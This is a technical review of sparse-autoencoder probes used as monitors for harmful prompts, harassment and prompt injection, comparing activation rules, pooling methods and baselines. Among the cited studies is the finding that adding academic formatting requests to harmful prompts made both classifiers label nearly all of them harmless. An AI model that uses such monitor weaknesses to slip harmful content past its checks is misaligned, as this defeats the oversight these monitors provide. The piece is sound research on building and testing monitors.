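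Smith and colleagues probed either each feature's maximum over the prompt or its value at a fixed token, the marker that ends the user's turn. The maximum was generally better, but the fixed token performed comparably. They think this is because the model naturally gathers information about harmfulness at the end of the turn. The task is therefore close to a single-token one with either method.

The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. A probe on one SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. SAE probes on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on familiar test data, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the raw probe.

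They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and measured how far its AUROC fell short of the raw probe's:

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the new data, the raw probe ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in fewer than one pair in 1,000. With the original SAE's reconstruction, this happened in about one pair in 20. But on familiar test data, the same reconstruction lowered the probe's performance by less than 0.002. Someone who tested a monitor only on data like its training set would have concluded that the SAE preserved everything relevant.

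This experiment avoids the problem of choosing latents, since x̂ depends on all of them, but it can't separate the loss caused by the cut from the loss caused by the dictionary. In the second row of the table, fine-tuning on chat reduced the loss on the new data by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, so at least some of the original loss probably came from what the SAE had learned. The SAEs used JumpReLU, so we can't tell from these numbers whether TopK would have lost more or less.

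The SAE may also have contributed to the raw probe's success. While examining which latents separated the classes, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The team cleaned up this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, and they point out that a raw probe might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

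### Other explanations for the gaps

Of these studies, only OpenAI's compares p with z. The others leave several explanations open, partly because their SAE probes differ from their raw probes in more than the SAE:

| Study | Rule in use when probing | What the SAE probe read |
|---|---|---|
| Tillman and Mossing | JumpReLU with one threshold, L0 of 64 on average | 1,000 latents, before or after the cut |
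| Kantamneni and colleagues, main experiments | JumpReLU | 16 or 128 latents |
| Bricken and colleagues | ReLU with an L1 penalty | All latents, with or without the error probe's output |
| Smith and colleagues | JumpReLU | 1 to 50 latents, or the whole reconstruction |
| Bondielli and colleagues | Apparently TopK | About 500 latents |

In the 113-task study, probes did better on nearly every task as Q, the number of latents they used, rose from 1 to 512, so the probes with 16 or 128 latents missed readable information that TopK had kept. Part of that study's gap between x and z therefore comes from the limit on Q and would have existed without any zeroing.

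The choice of latents for each probe is a subtler problem. When researchers select latents by difference of class means, the cut affects the selection, so a probe on p and a probe on z usually read different latents. If the probe on p does better, it may be using a latent that is nearly always zero after the cut, or 1,000 rows that happen to combine into a good raw probe. Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing one list of latents and training two probes on it, one with the values before the cut and one with the values after. Adding the surviving latents to both probes would also prevent the first from doing better merely because its scores contain crosstalk from latents that TopK kept.

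Regularisation can bias a comparison between SAE probes and raw probes in either direction. Tillman and Mossing set its strength with a parameter C, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty on large weights. The best value was 0.1 for SAE probes and 0.001 for raw probes. A researcher who used the same value for both would handicap one of them and might attribute the result to the SAE. Tillman and Mossing used an L1 penalty for SAE probes and an L2 penalty for raw probes, but the type of penalty made no difference to performance in practice.

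Restricting a probe's inputs is a form of regularisation, and it sometimes helps. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. They then used the majority vote to score several probes that had been trained on the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text did better than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than the raw probe. Over all the sentences, the three had about the same accuracy. The single latent presumably discards a lot of information about each sentence, including whatever the raw probe used to learn the wrong labels.

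Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects more generally to reading much into such comparisons. Replying to the Google DeepMind results, he argued that even a perfect SAE, whose latents were all understandable and left nothing out, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he thinks this could be false however good the SAE is. One of the study's authors answered that he would have been satisfied with SAE probes that came close to the raw probe, and that a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

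Marks's objection is strong against the probes with few latents, because a concept like harmful intent may depend on dozens of other latents. It is much weaker against the probe on the reconstruction. If an SAE left nothing out, x̂ would equal x, and the two probes would perform identically. The drop of 0.048 on new data therefore means that the reconstruction left out or distorted something the raw probe relied on.

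## Probes on a whole text with max-pooling and its alternatives

A last-token probe gives the SAE one chance to register a concept, although the language model computes an activation for every token of the text. Max-pooling uses all of them. For each latent i, it takes the largest value over the tokens t:

m_i = max over t of z_{t,i}

The result is one vector of n numbers, however long the text is. A latent that TopK set to zero at the last token still has a positive value in m if TopK kept it at an earlier one.

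With k = 64, a text of 200 tokens has up to 200 × 64 = 12,800 surviving entries, compared with 64 at its last token. The pooled vector has fewer non-zero latents than surviving entries because many latents survive at several tokens. In Anthropic's experiments with prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues reported that pooling gave about 100 times more active latents per prompt.

Suppose the second sentence of a long message contains a threat, and the threat latent scores 5 on the word "regret". At the last token it scores 0.9, below the cutoff of 3, so TopK sets it to zero. Max-pooling still gives m_i = 5 because it uses the score from "regret". If the 0.9 is a trace of the threat, TopK has removed useful information. But the model may not have carried the threat forward to the last token, in which case the 0.9 is noise, TopK has removed nothing useful, and a probe on that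 token's raw activation would miss the threat too.

A pooled probe can therefore beat a last-token probe just by reading more tokens, even if the TopK cut isn't the problem. Probing the pre-activations as well separates the two effects. Pre-activations are taken before the cut, so any improvement from last-token to pooled pre-activations comes from reading more tokens. The difference between pooled pre-activations and pooled latent activations then shows what the cut removes from the text as a whole.

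Pooling also lets an SAE probe beat a probe on the last token's raw activation without violating the data-processing inequality. The inequality implies that the code z holds no more information than the activation x at the same token, but the pooled code draws on the activations of 200 tokens.

### Cutting before or after the maximum

If the cut is a fixed threshold θ that isn't negative, it makes no difference whether it comes before or after the maximum. Write c for the JumpReLU rule with threshold θ. For one latent with scores p_1, …, p_T over the text:

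max over t of c(p_t) = c(max over t of p_t)

To prove this, let M be the largest score. If M > θ, the token with score M passes the cut and keeps its score. Every other token contributes either its own score, which is at most M, or 0, which is below M because θ ≥ 0. Both sides therefore equal M. If M ≤ θ, no token passes, so both sides equal 0.

The cut changes a latent's max-pooled value only if the latent stays below its threshold at every token in the text.

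TopK doesn't have this property because its cutoff depends on the other scores at each token. Take three latents, k = 1 and two texts of two tokens each:

| | Scores at token 1 | Scores at token 2 | Maximum without a cut | Maximum after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (5, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 0, 2) |
| Text B | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 0) |

In text A, the middle latent's highest score, 3, falls on the token where the first latent scores 5, so TopK removes it. TopK keeps the last latent's score of 2 because the other latents score lower on that token. The two texts have the same pooled pre-activations but different pooled codes, so no rule applied to the pooled pre-activations could reproduce the result of applying TopK before pooling.

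Under TopK, a latent disappears from the max-pooled code only if it misses the top k at every token. If it makes the top k at some tokens but not where it is strongest, its pooled value is reduced. For example, if a threat latent scores 3 in a dense passage where the cutoff is 4, and 1 in a plain sentence where the cutoff is 0.5, its pooled value is 1 instead of 3.

### OpenAI's pooled probes

Tillman and Mossing compared max-pooled pre-activations with max-pooled latent activations on GPT-4o and found no substantial difference in classification performance. They concluded that applying an activation function before max-pooling is not important for classification.

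Their probes used JumpReLU with one shared threshold instead of TopK, so the identity above explains most of this result. The two pooled vectors agree exactly on every latent that fired anywhere in the text. They also selected the probes' 1,000 latents after pooling, by difference of class means, which tends to select latents with large pooled values in one class. Those latents probably fire often enough for the threshold to make little difference.

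Scores that stay below the threshold throughout a text probably carry little information after max-pooling anyway. Suppose the noise in a latent's score has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from token to token. Its largest value over 200 tokens is then about 2.7 on average. A faint mention that adds 0.9 at a single token will rarely change even the maximum of the pre-activations.

The comparison supports only the claim that cutting activations with a fixed threshold reduces a max-pooled probe's performance slightly. Strict TopK could reduce it more, for the reason in the two-token example, but Tillman and Mossing didn't test it. The loss should be smaller on long texts, since a latent needs to reach the top 64 on only one token.

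Tillman and Mossing report that SAE probes did substantially better with pooling than with last-token latent activations. With plenty of training data, pooled SAE probes did about as well as probes on a text with a question added at the end. For harassment, a pooled probe on just 10 latents was competitive when it had the most training data. Tillman and Mossing suspect that pooling collects evidence from tokens throughout the text, and that a question makes the model gather the same evidence at the last token. This would explain why pooled SAE probing alone roughly matched the best combination of the two methods on harassment.

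The parallel is limited because max-pooling can only pick up a concept that the model has already encoded, almost linearly, at some token, whereas a question might cause the model to compute something new.

On sentiment, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token methods when there was little training data. Tillman and Mossing attribute this to the pooling rather than the SAE, because they think the earlier tokens mainly add noise. For example, a film review might praise the actors before calling the film a waste of time. Max-pooling keeps the peak activations of the latents for praise, even though the model may represent the review as negative overall by the end.

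They also tested how well the probes transfer to new kinds of text. For harassment and violence, they split the data once by language and once by whether the text was a conversation, then trained on one part and tested on the other. When matched for performance on familiar data, pooled SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token raw probes in two of the four cases. The pooled SAE probes were weakest at transferring from English to other languages, while the methods performed more similarly on the conversation split. As with the "living room" latent, either the encoder or the threshold could be the cause, and running the transfer test on pooled pre-activations would help tell which.

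### Pooling raw activations

Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate was much less useful. Tillman and Mossing say in one place that it lowers performance and in another that it improves it only a little. They explain that max-pooling makes sense only if each coordinate is meaningful on its own, as SAE latents are meant to be.

For example, suppose a concept corresponds to the direction (1, −1) in two raw coordinates, so its strength at a token is the first coordinate minus the second.

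| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Maximum of each coordinate | Largest strength of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Concept absent | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

The concept pushes the second coordinate down, and a maximum ignores low values, so both texts have the same pooled raw vector. An SAE latent with encoder row (1, −1) has a pooled value of 4 in one text and 2 in the other. The SAE combines the coordinates before pooling, whereas a probe on pooled raw coordinates can combine them only after pooling has removed the difference between the texts.

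This is an advantage of the encoder and does not depend on the TopK cut. It also means that pooled raw coordinates are a weak baseline, which a pooled SAE probe can easily beat because raw coordinates pool badly. The SAE probe can also beat a last-token raw probe, because that probe reads only one token.

### Anthropic's synthetic and human-written prompts

In the Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues, whether pooling helped depended on where the test prompts came from. On synthetic prompts, pooling let SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on every dataset. On the "human" dataset, last-token latents did better than pooled ones in the 18-layer model, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

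Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that with about 100 times more active latents to choose from, the classifier may overfit to peculiarities of the synthetic data. One peculiarity they had already found was that a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headers, fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets. Most of those prompts were harmless, and the classifier had learned to treat the latent as a sign of harmlessness. When they removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed the same on the human one.

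They then wrote three formatting requests that activate this latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The SAE classifier labeled nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The raw classifier made the same mistake, so this weakness comes from the training data and isn't specific to latents. But max-pooling makes it easier for a misleading phrase to have an effect, because the phrase counts wherever it occurs and later text can't lower the maximum.

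Other results from the study are more favourable to SAE probes. On a test set of synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64 (which represents text as letters and digits), the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90. This gap was wider than on the untranslated prompts. The result conflicts with the poor transfer between languages found at OpenAI. One difference is that only Anthropic's SAE was trained on extra text about the subject of its task.

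Bricken and colleagues also report that max-pooling raw activations helped on the synthetic datasets, contrary to OpenAI's finding. Using only the last token and taking the maximum over tokens, the two methods they tried, both discard information. Bricken and colleagues suggest replacing them with pooling that learns which tokens matter.

### Attention-pooled baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues built such a baseline for raw activations. For a text with activations x_1, …, x_T, their attention-pooled probe computes

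score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The probe learns two vectors of length d from the labelled examples. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe reads from that token. The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose x_t · q is 0, 4 and 0 for three tokens, and x_t · v is 0.5, 3 and −1. The weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so the score is about 2.9, close to the middle token's value of 3. A plain average would give 0.8, and a last-token probe would give −1. If q is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the score is the average of x_t · v. If q is a large multiple of v, the score is close to the maximum of x_t · v, so the probe can do what max-pooling does for a latent, but in a direction learned from the labels.

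They drew a random sample from their 113 tasks and used Q = 128 latents. They describe the sample as 60 tasks, but their table of results lists 46, and all their percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 46:

| SAE probe | Raw baseline | Share of tasks the SAE probe wins | Wins out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% | 1 |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% | 9 |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% | 4 |

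The last row uses the version of each probe chosen on validation data. Giving the raw probe access to the whole text removed more than half of the SAE probe's wins. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of pooled SAE probes comes from evidence at other tokens, which a raw probe can use too. Four wins remain, so the result doesn't show that all of the benefit comes from this evidence. The numbers are small enough that a different sample of tasks could change them noticeably.

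Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain Anthropic's positive result. For the pooled comparison, Anthropic took the maximum of each raw coordinate, a method that worked poorly in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests. The same concern partly applies to OpenAI's comparison, because Tillman and Mossing did not include an attention-pooled probe. They did try raw activations at the last token, their maximum, and their average after scaling each activation to length 1.

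With few labelled examples, an SAE probe could have an advantage over an attention-pooled probe, because the SAE has already learned thousands of directions from unlabelled text, while the attention-pooled probe has to learn both its token weights and its direction from the labels. The win rates above don't test this, and scarce data gave SAE probes no advantage in the last-token experiments.

### When an average or a sum works better

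Max-pooling is a good choice if one strong mention decides the label, but it ignores how often a concept occurs. If a latent for hostility has a value of 1.2 at one token in one message and at ten tokens in another, and is zero elsewhere, both messages have a maximum of 1.2, but their sums are 1.2 and 12.

Which rule is better also depends on whether there is a cut. Consider one latent on texts of 200 tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in its scores. In one scenario, the concept adds 5 to the score at a single token before the last. In the other, it adds 0.9 at every token. The AUROC for distinguishing these texts from pure noise is approximately:

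| What the concept adds | Cut | Last token | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at one earlier token | None | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 5 at one earlier token | Threshold of 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 at every token | None | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 at every token | Threshold of 3 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

When a weak concept is present at every token, the cut lowers the last-token probe's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.51, which is about chance. It barely changes the AUROC of the maximum in either scenario. In a text of 200 tokens, a weak but persistent concept usually pushes the score above 3 on at least one token, and texts without the concept reach that score much less often.

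When scores are averaged instead, the cut makes the concept easier to read. Without it, averaging the pre-activations dilutes a single strong mention among 199 noisy scores, and the AUROC is only 0.60. A threshold of 3 removes most of the noise before averaging and raises the AUROC to 0.96. The table only shows the direction of these effects, because real scores are correlated between neighbouring tokens and real texts vary in length.

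Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed latent activations over all the tokens of a text. They used public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 with an L0 close to 100, on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages. Before summing, they sometimes kept only the N largest activations at each token, with N = 20 or 50, and set the others to zero. They call this step max-pooling, although it applies a TopK cut within each token and does not take a maximum over tokens.

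The classifiers did better with N = 50 than with N = 20. This is useful evidence about the effect of discarding activations because both cases use the same encoder, unlike comparisons between SAEs trained with different L0. With an L0 of 100, keeping 20 activations removes about four fifths of those that passed the threshold. Some of the removed activations evidently helped the classifier, even after summing over the text.

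They also tried replacing each latent's sum F_i with a yes-or-no value:

b_i = 1 if F_i > 1, and 0 otherwise

Applying the threshold to all activations worked about as well as the best version that kept only the N largest activations per token. Combining the threshold with that selection worked less well. Gallifant and colleagues recommend the version without selection because it takes less compute and the threshold already filters out weak latents. The threshold also stops a latent that fires on every other word from dominating a long text. Anthropic's small decision trees worked in nearly the same way. Their thresholds were close to zero, so they mostly checked whether a latent, such as one for dangerous pathogens, had fired.

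Kantamneni and colleagues found that the yes-or-no values made SAE probes worse on their own tasks. But they applied the threshold of 1 to the maximum over tokens instead of the sum. A latent with activations of 0.4 at three tokens would pass the threshold with its sum of 1.2 but not with its maximum of 0.4. Their result is evidence against using yes-or-no values after max-pooling, but it isn't a close replication of the method with sums.

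In most of their text experiments, Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat both a classifier based on word counts and a probe on raw activations. The raw probe read only the last token, so the SAE classifier again received input from more of the text. Even so, for toxic messages in their original languages, the SAE classifier had a higher macro F1 (the average F1 over the classes) in only three of six comparisons, which covered three layers in each of two versions of Gemma 2 9B. It scored lower in the other three, and the differences ranged from −0.013 to +0.014.

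*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) makes a fairer comparison on detecting spam and dishonest answers by giving probes on raw activations and probes on SAE latents the same choice of pooling rules: the average, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted sum. The softmax gives larger values more weight, so for each coordinate its result lies between the average and the maximum. The paper also includes attention probes on raw activations. On Gemma-2-9B, an SAE with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408. This fits the idea that keeping more latents active helps, but the two SAEs also differ in size.

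In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used strict TopK SAEs for document search. They trained the SAEs, with 32,768 latents and k = 16, on the token activations of search models. They added up each latent's activations over a document, took the square root of the sum, and treated the result as a word count. They then ranked the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

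Summing activations worked slightly but consistently better than taking their maximum. Clavié and colleagues think this is because repeated weak activations add evidence that a maximum discards. Summing may help search more than monitoring, since a document that discusses a subject repeatedly is usually more relevant, whereas one clear threat is enough to make a message threatening.

The study also compares ranking by pooled latents with the search models' own methods. Contriever normally represents a whole document by a single dense vector. Ranking by pooled latents instead raised its average score on 15 search benchmarks from 0.415 to 0.474, where 1 is a perfect ranking. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a separate dense vector for every token, and pooled latents lowered its score from 0.547 to 0.500. As with the attention-pooled probes, the sparse code lost its advantage over dense activations once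 the dense method could use every token.

Clavié and colleagues found that training with a larger k did not meaningfully improve search results. Even with only 16 latents per token, a document of 200 tokens has up to 3,200 surviving entries, so a subject that matters to the document has many chances to appear among them. A subject mentioned only briefly has far fewer chances and can be lost if other latents outrank its own, but that loss would hardly change average search scores.

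## Whether other activation rules lose less

Pooling over a text and reading scores before the cut both work with an already trained SAE. Another option is to train the SAE under a different activation rule, in the hope that it discards less information. Most of the rules researchers have tried reconstruct activations at least as well as ordinary TopK or BatchTopK, but that doesn't guarantee better probes.

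### A budget that varies by token

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how many it needs. If k = 2 and two tokens have scores (5, 4, 3, 2) and (1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1), TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK ranks all eight scores together and keeps the largest four, which all belong to the first token. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the scores are accurate, the dropped scores add 13.2 to the squared error under TopK and only 1.4 under BatchTopK. But BatchTopK leaves the second token's code all zeros, so a probe has no active latents to use for that token.

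Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 to 24,576 latents and k of 16, 32 or 64. With k = 32, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error across the dictionary sizes and did less harm to GPT-2's predictions. With 12,288 latents, it also did better across the values of k. TopK with k = 32 uses 32 latents for every token, whereas the number varied under BatchTopK, and about one token in 128 used very few. The texts were 128 tokens long, so Bussmann and colleagues suspect that these were the first tokens, which have no context to represent.

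Applying either rule to an SAE trained under the other gave poor results, although OpenAI's similar swap from TopK to a fixed threshold did little harm. The rule evidently affects what the encoder learns as well as which scores are kept.

### Rare, strong latents

Under BatchTopK, a latent competes with latents on other tokens as well as on its own. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with extreme values crowd out weaker ones that fire consistently. The paper's Sampled-SAE first computes one number for each latent from its scores over the whole batch, such as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). BatchTopK then chooses only from the kℓ latents with the highest numbers. If ℓ is large enough to include every latent, the method is the same as ordinary BatchTopK.

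They trained SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and measured the accuracy of probes:

| Latents the probe reads (Q) | BatchTopK | Sampled-SAE (L2 norm, ℓ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.676 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| 5 | 0.802 | 0.851 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.856 |

(Oozeer and colleagues head the first column "Dataset", but the values and the rising accuracy suggest that it lists Q.)

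Sampled-SAE probed better than BatchTopK in two of the four rows despite worse reconstruction, leaving 4.7% of the variance unexplained compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK. The results are uneven, with a clear gain at Q = 5 and a loss at Q = 10. They come from one layer of one small model, so I would want a repeat run before relying on them.

Their explanation for the gain also has a problem. They say that the L2 norm favours steady latents, and that a latent firing at 10 on half of all samples would outscore one firing at 100 on 5% of them. But over 100 samples, the squares add up to 5,000 for the steady latent and 50,000 for the rare one, so the rare latent has the higher norm. Sampled-SAE did produce two to three times as many latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, but a small pool encourages this whatever score is used to select it. With ℓ = 5, the latents in the pool fire on 20%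 of the batch's tokens on average.

A small pool could be a serious drawback for monitoring. With k = 32 and ℓ = 5, only 160 latents can fire in the batch, and a latent for a rare harm may not be among them. Oozeer and colleagues planned to use artificial data with 1,024 known features to test which kinds of feature each rule recovers. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance in this data, but Sampled-SAE did so much worse that they postponed the comparison while they looked for the fault in training.

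### Large negative scores

If the six scores in the first worked example were (4.0, 2.5, 0.9, 0.8, −0.3, −3.0), TopK with k = 2 would keep 4.0 and 2.5. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes a rule of the same name that ranks scores by absolute size and preserves their signs, so it would keep 4.0 and −3.0. This lets a single latent represent both ends of a scale. One latent in the paper, for example, was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

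An ordinary TopK SAE can keep the negative end of a direction by learning a second latent that points the other way, which Sun and colleagues found SAEs often do. An AbsTopK SAE with n latents computes the same reconstruction as a TopK SAE with 2n latents arranged in opposite pairs. Only one latent of a pair is positive at a time, so the pair takes up one of the k places, just as the single AbsTopK latent does. AbsTopK therefore saves space in the dictionary, but each token is still limited to k active latents.

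Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. Some of this advantage presumably comes from AbsTopK having twice as many directions for the same number of latents. The comparison with JumpReLU is less convincing than the one with TopK, because Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

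They report that AbsTopK also beat both rules across a set of probing and steering tasks on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. It raised the model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17.0 to 78.2 with a TopK latent and to 81.3 with an AbsTopK latent. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.2 with TopK and to 75.9 with AbsTopK. The differences between TopK and AbsTopK are small, and they measure how well a latent controls the model, not how much a classifier can read from the code.

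### Penalties on the scores below the cut

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a penalty that trains a latent's score even on inputs where the latent misses the top k. They tried two versions separately, both computed from a, the vector of scores after setting negative ones to zero but before applying TopK:

R₁ = the sum of the entries of a that TopK removes

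R₂ = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂

The first pushes the removed scores toward zero. The second concentrates the scores on fewer latents without penalising their overall size. The square of R₂ gives the effective number of active latents. For example, R₂ is 2 for the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 4 active latents, and 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0), which gives 1.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one input in the batch. A latent that is never selected gets no gradient from reconstruction, so a penalty would only push it further down. In one configuration, dropping this restriction raised the number of dead latents under R₁ from 25 to 933, out of 8,192.

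Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on images, using vectors from three vision models and k of 32, 64 and 128. For the vision model CLIP on the ImageNet dataset with k = 64, the ordinary SAE explained 82.4% of the variance, and the penalised ones explained 82.4% and 82.6%. The results are close partly because they chose the strength of each penalty so that reconstruction got no worse. The latents became more coherent. A score for how similar a latent's activating images are to one another rose from 0.464 to 0.505 with R₁ and 0.483 with R₂.

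A linear probe on the full code identified the ImageNet class about 82% of the time with R₁, R₂, or no penalty, so neither penalty changed the total amount of readable information. When Jacquier and colleagues kept only the few largest activations for each image, R₂ improved the probe's accuracy, while R₁ made little difference. R₂ therefore concentrates the same information in fewer latents, which is useful when a short code is needed.

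Both penalties also fixed the problem that Gao and colleagues noticed when they kept more latents than in training. The ordinary SAE's error rose, but the penalised SAEs' error stayed almost flat, presumably because their scores below the cut had become too small to add much error. Pushing the removed scores toward zero may help a probe on pre-activations by suppressing crosstalk, but it could also suppress a faint, real concept. The reported probes read only the code after the cut, so they can't distinguish these effects.

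### Latents that carry over between tokens

The rules so far encode each token separately. If a threat latent fires on one word and misses the top k on the next, its value drops to zero, even if the threat still matters to the rest of the text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent a running state that fades gradually:

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) z_t

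Here z_t is the latent's activation at token t under BatchTopK, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns separately for each latent. The decoder takes the state h as input instead of z. With λ = 0.99, a single activation of 10 adds 0.1 to the state, and half of that remains after 69 tokens. With λ near zero, the latent behaves as in an ordinary SAE. A latent that BatchTopK sets to zero at every token still has a state of zero.

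The idea came from an experiment on ordinary SAEs. Luo and colleagues added the latent activations from an earlier token, with fitted weights, to the reconstruction of a later one. This reduced the later token's reconstruction error. The reduction disappeared when the earlier activations came from shuffled text, so some of the information missing from a token's latent activations was present in those of earlier tokens.

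Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 20. On Pythia-160M these explained 93% of the variance, compared with 94% for BatchTopK, and on Gemma-2-2B both explained 73%. The decoder received more than 20 non-zero values because the states of earlier latents persist. When they limited it to 20, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs.

The gains were in probe accuracy later in a text. Luo and colleagues used records of an AI agent handling emails, web pages and similar material, some of which contained a prompt injection (text meant to give the agent new instructions). They ran Gemma-2-2B over the records, trained a probe at the end of this untrusted material, and tested the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Ordinary SAEs and the latents with a low λ gave the strongest signal at the end of the material. Further on, probe accuracy on these fell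 towards chance, while the 1% of latents with the highest λ retained more of the signal.

The probes on ordinary SAEs read a single token, so a running maximum of ordinary latents, which never fades, would be a harder baseline to beat. The experiment still shows that an SAE can learn, without labels, how long to hold each latent. In a separate test, the slowest latents identified the current subject of a text almost as well as latents chosen using subject labels.

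### When k is too small for the dictionary

All these rules still need a value for k or L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that setting it too low damages the latents themselves, because mixing concepts becomes the best way to reduce reconstruction error.

Suppose anger accompanies 80% of threats, both concepts have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and only the threat latent can fire. If its decoder direction is purely "threat", the squared error is 1 when anger is present and 0 when it is absent, for an average of 0.8 across threats. If the direction is "threat plus 0.8 of anger", the squared error is 0.04 with anger and 0.64 without it, for an average of 0.16. Training therefore favours the mixed latent. If two latents could fire, the pure directions would give no error.

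Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this behaviour in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. They started another at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four features each absorbed a part of the fifth, positive if the fifth tended to occur with the latent's own feature and negative if it tended not to. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

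In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. A researcher comparing their errors at equal L0 would wrongly choose the trained SAE over the one with the true features. This weakens the reconstruction results for BatchTopK and AbsTopK, since a rule could reach a lower error at a small k partly by mixing concepts more effectively.

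The damage was also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked. An L0 that was too low affected every latent, while one that was too high throughout training mixed some latents but left many others correct.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real language model, so they used probe performance to judge L0. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3.2-1B, and tested probes on the collection of tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. For BatchTopK, probes with Q = 16 did best at an L0 of roughly 200. The average overlap between decoder directions was also lowest around this L0, just as it was lowest at the correct L0 in the artificial data. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. The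 best value may well differ for other models and layers, and the argument assumes that concepts correspond to directions.

Reading pre-activations can't fix this kind of damage. If the encoder row for threats has also shifted towards the anger direction, the latent's pre-activation is already higher on angry text. A linear probe on all the pre-activations could still separate threats from anger, because it is equivalent to a probe on the raw activation. But that probe would undo the SAE's decomposition, and the threat latent on its own would still be a poor detector.

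### Which limit matters most

Changing the activation rule has had little measurable effect on probe performance overall. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE, the newer types did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The newer types could still have a small benefit, though probably not a large one.

The fixed budget per token doesn't look like the main limit either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which have no such budget, both did poorly in probing when the average L0 was low. They differed mainly at high L0, where JumpReLU did much better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it helps for each latent to have its own threshold, as in JumpReLU, because a single global threshold can be too strict for some latents and too lenient for others.

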